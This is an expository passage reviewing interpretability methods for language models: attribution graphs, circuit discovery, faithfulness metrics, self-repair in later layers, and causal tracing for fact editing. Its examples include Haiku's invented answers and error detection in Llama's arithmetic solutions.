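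Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. To measure a node's influence on the output, it converts the inputs to each node into shares, ignoring their signs, then multiplies the shares along each path to the output and adds the results. Texas supplies 2.0 / 3.5 = 57% of the input to "say Austin". If "say Austin" supplies half the input to the logit for "Austin", this path gives Texas an influence of 0.57 × 0.5 = 0.29. The program keeps the most influential nodes. On one prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and a looser one kept 236. A completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes that the graph accounts for, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the larger.

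Researchers then label the remaining features by reading text that activates them, and group similar ones by hand. The resulting hypothesis is about the substitute model, so they test it by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the group of Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

Intervention tests have limits too, because the procedure holds some layers fixed, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore puts the most weight on changes in the model's output.

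### A familiar name and an invented answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it apologised for not finding a record of him. In the graph, the apology traced back to a group of "can't answer" features. Some of their input came from features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant. More came from "unknown name" features, which generic name features seem to switch on. Haiku therefore appears to decline by default.

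When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answered "Basketball".

The default fails when Haiku recognises a name but can't supply the fact. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the features for known answers and entities were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. They were inactive for Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, and Haiku said it couldn't confidently name a paper.

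The table shows what happened when they changed the features.

| Question | Normal response | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes gives words like "Hypothetical" |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Activate "unknown name" | Doesn't decline |
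| A paper by Batson | Declines | Activate "known answer" | Invents an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Suppress "known answer" and "known entity" | Eventually declines |

Four of the five results fit the diagnosis, but activating the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make Haiku decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers also had to change the features by much more than their normal activations to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

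This diagnosis is more informative than a list of neurons that predict false answers, because it suggests that errors are likely when a question is about a familiar person but the model lacks the particular fact. However, it rests on a single naturally occurring error. The Karpathy intervention shows that these features can control whether Haiku declines, but not that they were too active, since suppressing similar features also made Haiku hesitate about Jordan, whose sport it can name correctly. A stronger test would be to ask Haiku for papers by many researchers. If the diagnosis is right, the features' activity should depend on how familiar each name is, even when the model can't recall a paper.

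For the same reason, suppressing the features on every prompt would be a poor repair. Haiku would probably invent fewer papers but also decline more questions it can answer. A better repair might make the features depend on recalling the requested fact, but Lindsey and colleagues didn't try this.

Finding this mechanism also required comparing prompts. A graph normally includes only active features, but the Karpathy error happened partly because the "can't answer" features were suppressed. The researchers knew to look for those features because they had seen them active on the Batkin prompt. Without such a prompt, they would have had to search through tens of millions of inactive features.

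### Labelling the steps of a solution

Reading attribution graphs by hand isn't practical for thousands of solutions. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2025) automates part of the work with circuit-based reasoning verification (CRV). CRV builds an attribution graph for each step of a written solution, then uses measurements of the graph to predict whether the step is wrong.

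Zhao and colleagues trained a per-layer transcoder for each MLP block of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Each transcoder had 131,072 features, of which at most 128 could be active at once. The model solved three kinds of problem: Boolean expressions made of "True", "False", "and", "or" and "not"; arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers; and GSM8K word problems.

They labelled each step in the first two sets in two ways and kept only the steps where both labels agreed. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged each step. Separately, they asked the original model to write out the simplified expression after each step, and a program checked that its value hadn't changed. For example, reducing (3 + 5) × 2 to 8 × 2 passes because both expressions equal 16. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model's judgements and reviewed some by hand.

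They also discarded every step after the first wrong one, because a later step can be a correct calculation with a wrong number. This was sensible, because when four of the researchers labelled about 700 steps themselves, most of their disagreements with the larger model were about steps that followed an earlier error. They agreed with the model on 84.1% of the steps overall.

But requiring both labels to agree seems to have removed most of the errors from the data. Llama's published accuracy implies about 9,250 wrong answers to the 40,000 arithmetic problems, but the final dataset contains only about 1,900 wrong arithmetic steps. For Boolean expressions, there were about 3,900 wrong answers, and the dataset contains about 250 wrong steps. Each solution can supply at most one wrong step, so roughly four fifths of the failed arithmetic solutions and more than nine tenths of the failed Boolean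 ones have no wrong step in the dataset. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter was more likely to remove ambiguous errors. Their detection scores therefore apply mainly to clear-cut errors, which may be easier to detect.

### What the classifier measures

CRV prunes each graph to the nodes and arrows that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. It then computes three groups of measurements:

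- Overall: how many features are active, how probable the top next token is, and how widely the model spreads its probability over other tokens.
- Nodes: the average, maximum and spread of the features' activations, the nodes' influence on the output, the influence of the error nodes, and the number of active features in each layer.
- Connections: how densely the nodes are connected, whether a few of them act as hubs, whether the graph breaks into separate pieces, and how short the shortest path is from the prompt to the output.

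The classifier combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones. It has no information about what the features mean, so it treats a multiplication feature and a dog feature the same if their activations and connections are alike.

Zhao and colleagues measured detection mainly by AUROC, the probability that the classifier gives a random wrong step a higher error score than a random right one. Guessing gives 50%. On arithmetic, CRV scored 92.5%. Leaving out the connections lowered this to 90.9%, leaving out the overall measurements to 89.6%, and leaving out the node measurements to 88.3%. The shape of the graph therefore adds rather little. A classifier that used only the features' activations might do nearly as well without a graph, but the researchers don't report trying one.

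The choice of token also affects what the graph can explain. CRV traces the graph from the last token of a step, after the model has written its mistake. The logits at that token predict the next token, so the graph describes how the model continues after an error, and only indirectly how it made the error.

Zhao and colleagues also tried graphs from the last token before each step. AUROC fell from 75.9% to 68.7% on Boolean expressions and from 92.5% to 86.0% on arithmetic, but was almost unchanged on GSM8K (70.2% and 70.3%). Some signs of an error are evidently present before the model writes it. These earlier graphs would be more useful for debugging, even if detection is slightly less accurate, because they could show what led to the wrong step.

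### Detection scores

The table compares CRV with the best of five methods that use only the model's output probabilities or logits, and with the best of five that use its activations. Some of the latter measure how activations change from layer to layer, and others are classifiers trained on the average activation over a step. The last row gives the percentage of correct steps that CRV flags as errors when its threshold is set to catch 95% of incorrect steps.

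| Measure | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, best output-based method | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| AUROC, best activation-based method | 53.6% | 69.4% | 56.5% |
| AUROC, CRV | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| False alarms, CRV | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |

CRV has a clear lead on all three tasks. Its advantage persisted when the researchers compared only arithmetic problems with the same number of operators. This comparison controlled for length, which the classifier might partly have been detecting because longer expressions offer more chances to make a mistake.

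Wrong steps are so rare that even these scores lead to many false alarms. Of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. Catching 114 of them means also flagging about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3% of flagged steps are wrong. In GSM8K, 6.6% of all steps are wrong, and about 7.8% of the steps CRV flags at this setting are wrong, so a developer would have almost as much checking to do as before.

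The activation-based classifiers may also have been weaker than necessary. On Boolean expressions and GSM8K, they did best with activations from layer 0, the token embeddings, before the model has computed anything, and even then they scored only a few points above guessing. Later layers probably contain more useful information, since Gao and colleagues could often predict false trivia answers from a few neurons. Zhao and colleagues tried using only the last token's activations, but this worked slightly worse than using the average.

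The measurements are informative, because a much simpler linear classifier scored 76.4%, 89.5% and 73.8% using them. It is still unclear how much of that information requires a graph.

### Transfer between tasks

Zhao and colleagues also trained CRV on one task and tested it on the others. Each row gives AUROC for one training set.

| Trained on | Tested on Boolean | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
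|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 75.9% | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| Arithmetic | 61.6% | 92.5% | 57.0% |
| GSM8K | 45.8% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| All three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

The classifier transfers poorly between tasks. Between Boolean expressions and GSM8K, it does worse than guessing because it tends to rank correct steps as more suspicious than incorrect ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks produce different patterns in the graph.

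Another possibility is that normal graphs differ between the tasks. A word problem is longer and more varied than an expression made of "True" and "False", so a typical number of active features for one could be unusual for the other. Repeating the transfer test after rescaling each measurement to its own task's average and spread would help separate the two explanations.

A developer currently needs labelled errors from every kind of task the detector will cover. Training on all three tasks at once worked well for arithmetic and GSM8K but made detection on Boolean expressions more than ten points worse.

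### Correcting a step by changing one feature

In two examples, Zhao and colleagues used the graph to correct a mistake. The first expression was 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). The model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and got 98. CRV flagged this step, and its most important measurements pointed to an unusually high activation in a late layer. The researchers traced this to feature 91814 in the last layer, which was strongly associated with multiplication. They reran the model up to the mistake and set the feature to zero. The model then wrote 14 + 7 = 21, followed by the correct answer, 7 × 21 = 147.

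The second expression was −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and answered −42. The researchers suspected that a multiplication signal was too weak, so they amplified a multiplication feature. The model then multiplied −1 by 41 and got −41.

These interventions show that the two features can affect the steps, but they explain less about the mistakes than they seem to. The output of the last MLP block goes straight to the logits, so switching off feature 91814 can only change token scores. In the first example, the wrong step begins with "Multiply" and the corrected one with "Add", so preventing the model from writing "Multiply" there might have worked just as well. The researchers had probably found a way to change what Prakash and colleagues call the pivotal token, without finding out why the earlier layers led the model to multiply too soon.

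Zhao and colleagues present the examples as a proof of concept. They don't report how many other steps they tried to correct, or what happens when they switch off the same feature on problems where multiplication should come next. A useful trial would apply the procedure to every flagged step in a test set and count how many steps it corrects and how many it newly breaks, with randomly chosen active features as a control.

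### Missing information and the work of reading a graph

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that even in those cases, the findings covered only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The graphs also take considerable time and effort to interpret. A pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group the features automatically, but no method could produce all the groupings they needed, so they grouped them by hand.

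Labelling features by hand leads to mistakes. For two-digit addition, researchers could check every feature against all 10,000 possible problems, and they found numerous errors in their original labels, which were based on reading examples of text. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect the problem to be worse for features that represent vaguer concepts, such as different kinds of refusal.

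Error nodes sometimes hide nearly everything of interest. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

Because attention is frozen, a graph also can't show why a head attended to a particular token, only what information it moved from there. For example, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945, when a multiple-choice question asked when the Second World War ended. The graph traced this choice to a feature that marks the correct option, but didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this gap made a graph essentially useless. The gap is likely to matter for word problems, where a model can make a mistake by using the wrong number from the question.

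CRV inherits these gaps and also requires a lot of computation. Training its transcoders took 32 H200 graphics processors, and each step of a solution needs its own graph. Zhao and colleagues say the whole process takes orders of magnitude more computation than the simpler detectors, and they recommend it for research rather than for checking answers in a working product. They tested it on only one model, so they don't know whether the same patterns occur in larger ones.

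### The circuit-tracer library

Other researchers can now build these graphs without writing their own code. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed an open library, circuit-tracer, in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. According to *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), earlier tools for finding, viewing and verifying circuits were complex and spread across several libraries. circuit-tracer calculates the graph for a model that already has transcoders, displays it in a browser, and lets the user set new feature values and see how the output changes. Zhao and colleagues used its code to compute their graphs.

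Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, also generates graphs on request. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) announced this service and a new way to label features automatically. The method uses the tokens a feature promotes, which makes it better at recognising features that cause the model to write a particular word.

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues later reviewed the method with researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode. By then, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, and several groups had reproduced many of the original findings in small open models. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas activated Texas features before "say Austin" features, and some paths again ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

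In their experiments on GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders generally captured more of the model's computation than per-layer ones, even with the same number of parameters, although the difference wasn't dramatic. The researchers recommend training transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the graph. Relying on the transcoder alone to keep the number of features small gave worse results.

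Two known problems with attribution graphs matter especially for debugging. Each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model added 57 and 39 without revealing a general method for addition. Transcoders can also break up a structure that the model uses as a whole. Researchers have evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them with something like trigonometry, but the graphs show separate features for particular combinations of digits. A developer relying on such a graph might change a few of these features and correct one sum without correcting the method behind it.

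Researchers have also proposed an extension that includes the attention computations, but the group had not yet reproduced it on an open model.

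## Whether the pathway found is the one the network uses

Attribution graphs describe a substitute for the network. Most other methods analyze the network itself, but they can still pick the wrong components or miss important ones.

### Small pathways that reproduce an answer

A natural way to find a pathway is to remove as many neurons as possible while keeping the output the same. *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2018) does this for single images. The method multiplies activations by gates, then trains the gates to preserve the output while keeping the sum of their values small. In VGG-16, it could remove about 87% of the network without changing the prediction. Wang, Su and colleagues called what remained the critical data routing path, and reported that these paths differed between classes and on adversarial images.

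As Khakzar and colleagues found, such a search can keep neurons that were inactive in the original run. An invented network with four neurons shows how. Neurons A and B in the first layer have activations of 2 and 3, and the rest of the network is

C = max(0, B − 1) = 2

D = max(0, A − B) = 0

score = C + D = 2

Here B activates C and keeps D switched off. If we remove A and D, B and C still give a score of 2. If we remove B and C instead, nothing suppresses D, so it rises to 2 and the score is again 2. Each remaining pair reproduces the output exactly with two neurons, so the search could return either. But in the original run, D was off and A had no effect on the score.

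Ranking the neurons by activation times gradient avoids this mistake. B gets 3, C gets 2, and A and D get zero. Khakzar and colleagues proved that an inactive neuron has a Shapley value of zero if removing a neuron means setting its activation to zero.

They also tested what the selected pathways respond to by generating images that maximised VGG-16's score for "fig" using only the neurons in a given pathway. Pathways chosen by contribution produced recognisable figs, while most of those chosen by pruning produced something like noise. The exception was Wang and colleagues' method with its original starting values, which set every gate fully open and so keep the search close to the neurons that were initially active. The published paths were therefore probably better than the pruning rule alone would produce, but only because of a setting that, according to Khakzar and colleagues, the original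 work didn't discuss.

In another test, they used the pathways to score pixels, deleted the highest-scoring pixels from every image, and retrained the network. Accuracy should drop a lot if those pixels carried the useful evidence. On CIFAR-10, the area under the accuracy curve (lower is better) was 0.57 for the pathway scores and 0.74 for the same formula applied directly to pixels. But Grad-CAM, an older method that doesn't select a pathway, scored 0.58, so the test supports the pixel scores more than the pathways.

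Ranking by contribution also misses neurons that should have been active but weren't, like the suppressed features in the case of Haiku's invented paper.

The wrong selection rule can make a repair useless. If a developer fine-tuned only A and D on the input above, the training wouldn't change anything. D is off, so the gradient is zero for all the weights into and out of it, and A influences the score only through D.

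### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Researchers usually defend a circuit by citing its faithfulness score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices that go into this measurement, including what value to substitute, which tokens to ablate at, and whether to ablate whole components or single connections. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices.

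They then re-tested the best-known circuit in a language model. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) identified the attention heads responsible and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference between the two names. That test replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages over similar prompts containing three different names.

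The score changed a lot when Miller and colleagues varied details of the ablation. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised the median well above 100%, even though the original researchers had described their circuit in terms of connections. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages lowered the score, and so did ablating at every token instead of only those the circuit left out. Some combinations gave scores below 0%. Averaging over more prompts raised the score.

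The result also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 / 2.25 = 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. The problem is more extreme in the real data, where a few prompts score tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model fairly well on average but poorly on many single prompts, which is a problem for a developer who wants to explain one particular failure.

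Patching can add information as well as remove it. Another published circuit recalls which of three sports a named athlete plays. When Miller and colleagues replaced all the model's activations with averages, the model got about a third of the answers right, as expected from guessing. When they instead used activations from a prompt about an athlete who played a different sport, it got none right, because the patched activations supplied the wrong answer.

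To find out which ablation gives the right circuit, researchers used a transformer compiled from a short program, so the true mechanism was known. The program computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in the transformer carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Patching replaces the connection's value with the value from another input, which changes nothing, so this method leaves the connection out of the circuit. Zero ablation includes it, because setting the value to zero destroys information the program needs.

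Three search methods based on patching seemed to fail in earlier tests because researchers had counted that connection as part of the right answer. After Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and removed the mismatch, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

Two faithfulness scores can differ without either being wrong. Zero ablation of GPT-2 tests for everything the model needs to produce the right name, including whatever determines that a name comes next. Replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts leaves that part intact, so it tests only how the model picks between the names. For a repair, the ablation should resemble the planned change. Zero ablation previews the effect of deleting a component, but it is a poor guide to retraining that component to tell two cases apart.

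### Six search methods on the same task

Seth and colleagues compared six search methods on the task with the two names, using their software library, CircuitKIT. Edge attribution patching and its integrated-gradients version appeared earlier in connection with gradients. The other four methods work as follows:

- EAP-GP also averages gradients, but along a path that adapts to the model instead of a straight line.
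- ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output too much.
- IBCircuit trains a mask over the components.
- CD-T splits every activation into a relevant part and a remainder, and tracks both through the network.

The researchers gave each method 256 prompts for finding a circuit and scored it on 256 prompts. They computed the patching score by replacing activations outside the circuit with those from a corrupt prompt, and the ablation score by setting the outside activations to zero. On both scales, a score of 1 means the circuit's output matches the full model's, and 0 means it matches the full model's output on the corrupt prompt. The next column shows how many of each method's 15 top-ranked components are among the 15 heads in the published circuit. The times include both tests.

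| Method | Patching | Ablation | Published heads in top 15 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 s |
| Integrated-gradients version | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 s |
| EAP-GP | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 s |
| ACDC | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 s |
| IBCircuit | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 s |
| CD-T | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 s |

EAP-GP finds the most published heads and has a perfect patching score, but its circuit nearly fails when the rest of the model is set to zero. CD-T does well on both the patching and zeroing tests, even though its top 15 includes no published heads.

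That zero is weaker evidence against CD-T than it seems. CD-T gave 12 of its 15 places to MLP blocks, which are all the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Small. The published circuit contains none because, as Miller and colleagues explain, its discoverers reasoned that the task only requires moving information between tokens, which attention heads do. CD-T may have found components that the published circuit left out by design. It may also have ranked the blocks highly because the model needs them for almost everything.

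The perfect patching scores aren't very impressive either, since at this setting a circuit keeps about 70% of the model's components. In a separate run of the integrated-gradients version, Seth and colleagues reported a circuit of 46 components, about 30% of the heads and MLP blocks. It still scored 0.97 on patching but only 0.33 on ablation.

ACDC took 55 minutes and performed worst, but the comparison didn't suit it because it selects a variable number of connections, which the researchers had to convert into a fixed number of components. They also ran each method only once, so small differences between the methods mean little.

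### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit could pass all of these tests. Nobody can check every possible circuit in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

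They ran each possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit that fitted the activations. A network can also compute the function itself in more than one way. It can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it can check whether the first is 1 without the second and whether the second is 1 without the first.

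They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that, when altered, behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different ways altogether.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, but adding more than about four functions didn't reduce it further. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

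These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless connection to a working circuit makes another working circuit. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may differ from such tiny networks. But two different algorithms that both pass intervention tests are harder to dismiss. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't narrow the choice to one.

They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the network. That seems right for repairs, but two circuits can agree on every input in the repair set and still predict different results from a change. The developer should look for an intervention on which they disagree. In the four-neuron network, the answer comes through B and C in one account and through A and D in the other. Removing C from the full network reduces the score to 0, which only the first account predicts.

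### Redundant components

Sometimes the network does use two routes. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of gate that combine components. In an AND gate the later component needs all its inputs, in an OR gate any one is enough, and in an ADDER gate each input contributes a share.

Most searches corrupt parts of a clean run, which makes it hard to find OR gates, where either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour. A search that tests components in turn can remove the first of the two without any effect. Removing the second then breaks the behaviour, so the search keeps it. Testing them in the reverse order would keep the first instead, which helps to explain why repeated searches can return different circuits. A gradient estimate tends to miss both, because a small change to either has no effect while the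 other is working. The loss used to train a mask includes a penalty for every component kept, which favours dropping one of the two.

A faithfulness test won't detect that a circuit omits a duplicate pathway, because one duplicate is enough to reproduce the behaviour. A completeness test will, because the experimenter removes the circuit from the full model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. If a duplicate remains, the behaviour survives. But searching only for completeness can miss necessary inputs. Removing one input to an AND gate is enough to break it, so the smallest complete circuit leaves out the others.

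Chen and colleagues solve this by searching twice, once by corrupting a clean run and once by restoring a corrupted one. Connections found only by corrupting belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. This takes only a fixed multiple of the computation of an ordinary search. But the two searches must be equally strict, or the method will misclassify some ADDER connections. In their experiments, OR gates typically linked backup paths for the same function.

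The scheme is a simplification, and it has no gate for a component that suppresses another, as B suppresses D. Still, its warning about duplicates is important for repairs. Suppose two heads each copy the wrong name to the output, and either is enough to cause the error. A developer who finds and retrains only one of them will see no improvement, and may abandon a diagnosis that was half right. It is more dangerous if the second head has only a weak effect on the test inputs, because the repair will look complete but the error will return on inputs where that effect is stronger. Removing all the suspected components together and testing on new failures is a reasonable safeguard.

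### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can also mislead because the rest of the network responds to it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so would be an obvious explanation for the compensation.

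The backup heads mentioned earlier were found on one narrow task, but models also compensate for ablated heads more generally. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on the full range of training text and found compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

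Part of the compensation for a removed head comes from rescaling. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head's output can make the stream smaller, which reduces the divisor and increases the other contributions. If the divisor falls from 5 to 4, they grow by 25%. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that counteract a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed.

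Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this second mechanism explains most of what looks like repair. On their account, the later components were already counteracting the earlier component and stop when it is removed, rather than switching on in response to damage.

To test this, the researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the two answers. They varied the activations of those neurons by degrees instead of deleting the neurons. A dose of +1 leaves a neuron at its normal activation, −1 gives it the activation from the opposite statement, and 0 puts it halfway between the two.

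The dose scale shows why zero ablation can have odd effects. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one, so the midpoint is 4. For the true statement, setting the activation to zero is a dose of −2, which takes it past its value on the false statement. For the false statement, the same ablation is a dose of +2, which makes the neuron's signal for "false" stronger than normal. An experimenter who assumes that setting the activation to zero removes the neuron's signal would misread both results.

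If a later component acts as a backup that switches on, its contribution should stay flat as the dose falls and then suddenly start to rise. D in the four-neuron network does this, since it stays at zero until B drops below 2. If the component has been opposing the signal all along, its contribution should follow a straight line:

contribution = baseline + slope × dose

The results looked like straight lines. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses, and it predicted two doses in between with a median error of 9% of the component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning they opposed the original signal. The final rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

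This is good evidence that many apparent backups are standing opposition, but it doesn't show that all of them are. The researchers picked components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model. On the two-name task, three of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2 didn't follow the straight-line rule. The researchers point out that testing doses between the fitted ones can't rule out other smooth curves.

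Both kinds of compensation can make a shortlist misleading. Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of a wrong answer, and a later one subtracts 2 in response. Removing the first lowers the score by only 3, so it ranks below a component that adds 4 and whose effect is not offset. The drop of 3 correctly predicts the effect of a repair that deletes only that component, but it understates how much the component contributes to the error. With a true backup, removing a component can have no effect. In the four-neuron network, removing B leaves the score at 2, although B produced the original answer. Removing B and D together lowers the score to 0.

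A developer can check whether later layers are compensating for a removed component by comparing the component's direct contribution to the logits with the effect of removing it. If the contribution is large but the effect is small, something later is probably compensating, and it's worth removing both together. Restricted fine-tuning is less vulnerable to this problem during training because it measures the error at the final output, after the later layers have responded. But it can only train components that were already selected.

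### Checking a diagnosis

Using more than one kind of ablation takes little extra work and can reveal a serious problem. Seth and colleagues looked for the circuit that makes a small Qwen model refuse harmful requests. With patching, the circuit recovered 85% of the difference between the model's responses to harmful and harmless requests. When they set everything outside the circuit to zero, the score was −2.61, so the isolated circuit leaned towards complying with harmful requests. Cutting scores off at zero would have hidden this reversal.

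Patching and ablation also gave different results on the task with the two names. Circuits in six model families all scored at least 0.91 with patching, but their ablation scores ranged from 0.24 in Gemma 2 2B to 1.00 in Phi-2.

Repeating the search on new samples of data shows whether the result depends on a few examples. Seth and colleagues ran the integrated-gradients search on three samples for each of two tasks in the same six models. On average, 80% to 92% of the components that appeared in either of two circuits appeared in both. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because two random selections of 70% of a model's components would overlap by about 54%. Repeating the search also can't reveal a systematic mistake. For example, a gradient search that misses duplicate components will probably miss them every time.

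A random circuit of the same size is therefore a useful comparison. The circuits scored between 1.2 and 7.2 times as high as random ones in the cases where Seth and colleagues could calculate a ratio. The ratio was lowest for Gemma 2 2B on the task with the two names, where the patching score had been perfect.

Rephrased inputs test whether the diagnosis covers the fault or only one way of asking. The Qwen refusal circuit kept its full patching score on paraphrased requests, but it contains 70% of the model's components, which makes a high score easier to achieve. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), however, found that circuits from different versions of the same task could share few connections, and that a circuit from one version could do badly on another. It proposes grouping the examples by how the model seems to process them, then finding a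 circuit for each group.

Checking whether the failures arise in the same way would be a sensible step before many repairs. A repair set may contain failures that look alike but have different causes, and a single circuit for all of them could describe none of them well. This could be why RESCUE's circuits for Qwen lost most of their benefit when the researchers reworded the problems.

Public benchmarks help developers choose a search method. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) ranks methods on a fixed set of tasks, so developers can avoid any that do badly on every task. According to Seth and colleagues, MIB can't take a user's own data, so it can't check the circuit behind a new failure. Miller and colleagues warn that comparing a method's circuit with a known "correct" circuit can mislead if the two come from different kinds of ablation.

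## Whether finding the pathway is what makes the repair work

A developer can correct an error by finding the right pathway and training only its components, yet still be wrong about why the repair worked. The network's other abilities may be preserved because the rest of the network is frozen, and training almost any components may correct the error. If so, a random selection would have worked as well.

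The repairs described so far mostly don't establish whether finding the pathway is what made them work. Prakash and colleagues' maths training did about as well without a mask, and Liu and colleagues switched off random rows as a test but didn't try retraining them.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

The fact-editing method ROME gets its default layer from causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The experimenter gives a model the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. In one example, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The experimenter then restores the original activations in a few neighbouring layers and measures how much of the probability returns:

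tracing effect = (probability after restoring − probability with noise) / (original probability − probability with noise)

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 47%, their tracing effect would be about 0.51. On average, the effects were largest in fairly early MLP layers, so ROME makes its edits there.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this reasoning holds for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, could recall. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace it with a false one, trying nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

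rewrite score = (new answer's probability after the edit − its probability before) / (1 − its probability before)

If tracing shows where to edit a fact, edits should work better at layers where that fact has a large tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score, a measure of edit success, was −0.13, slightly opposite to this prediction. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

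This is partly because ROME scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, and other goals such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

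The relationship was clearest when the model was trained to give the right answer despite noise in the subject. This task closely resembles causal tracing but has little practical use.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

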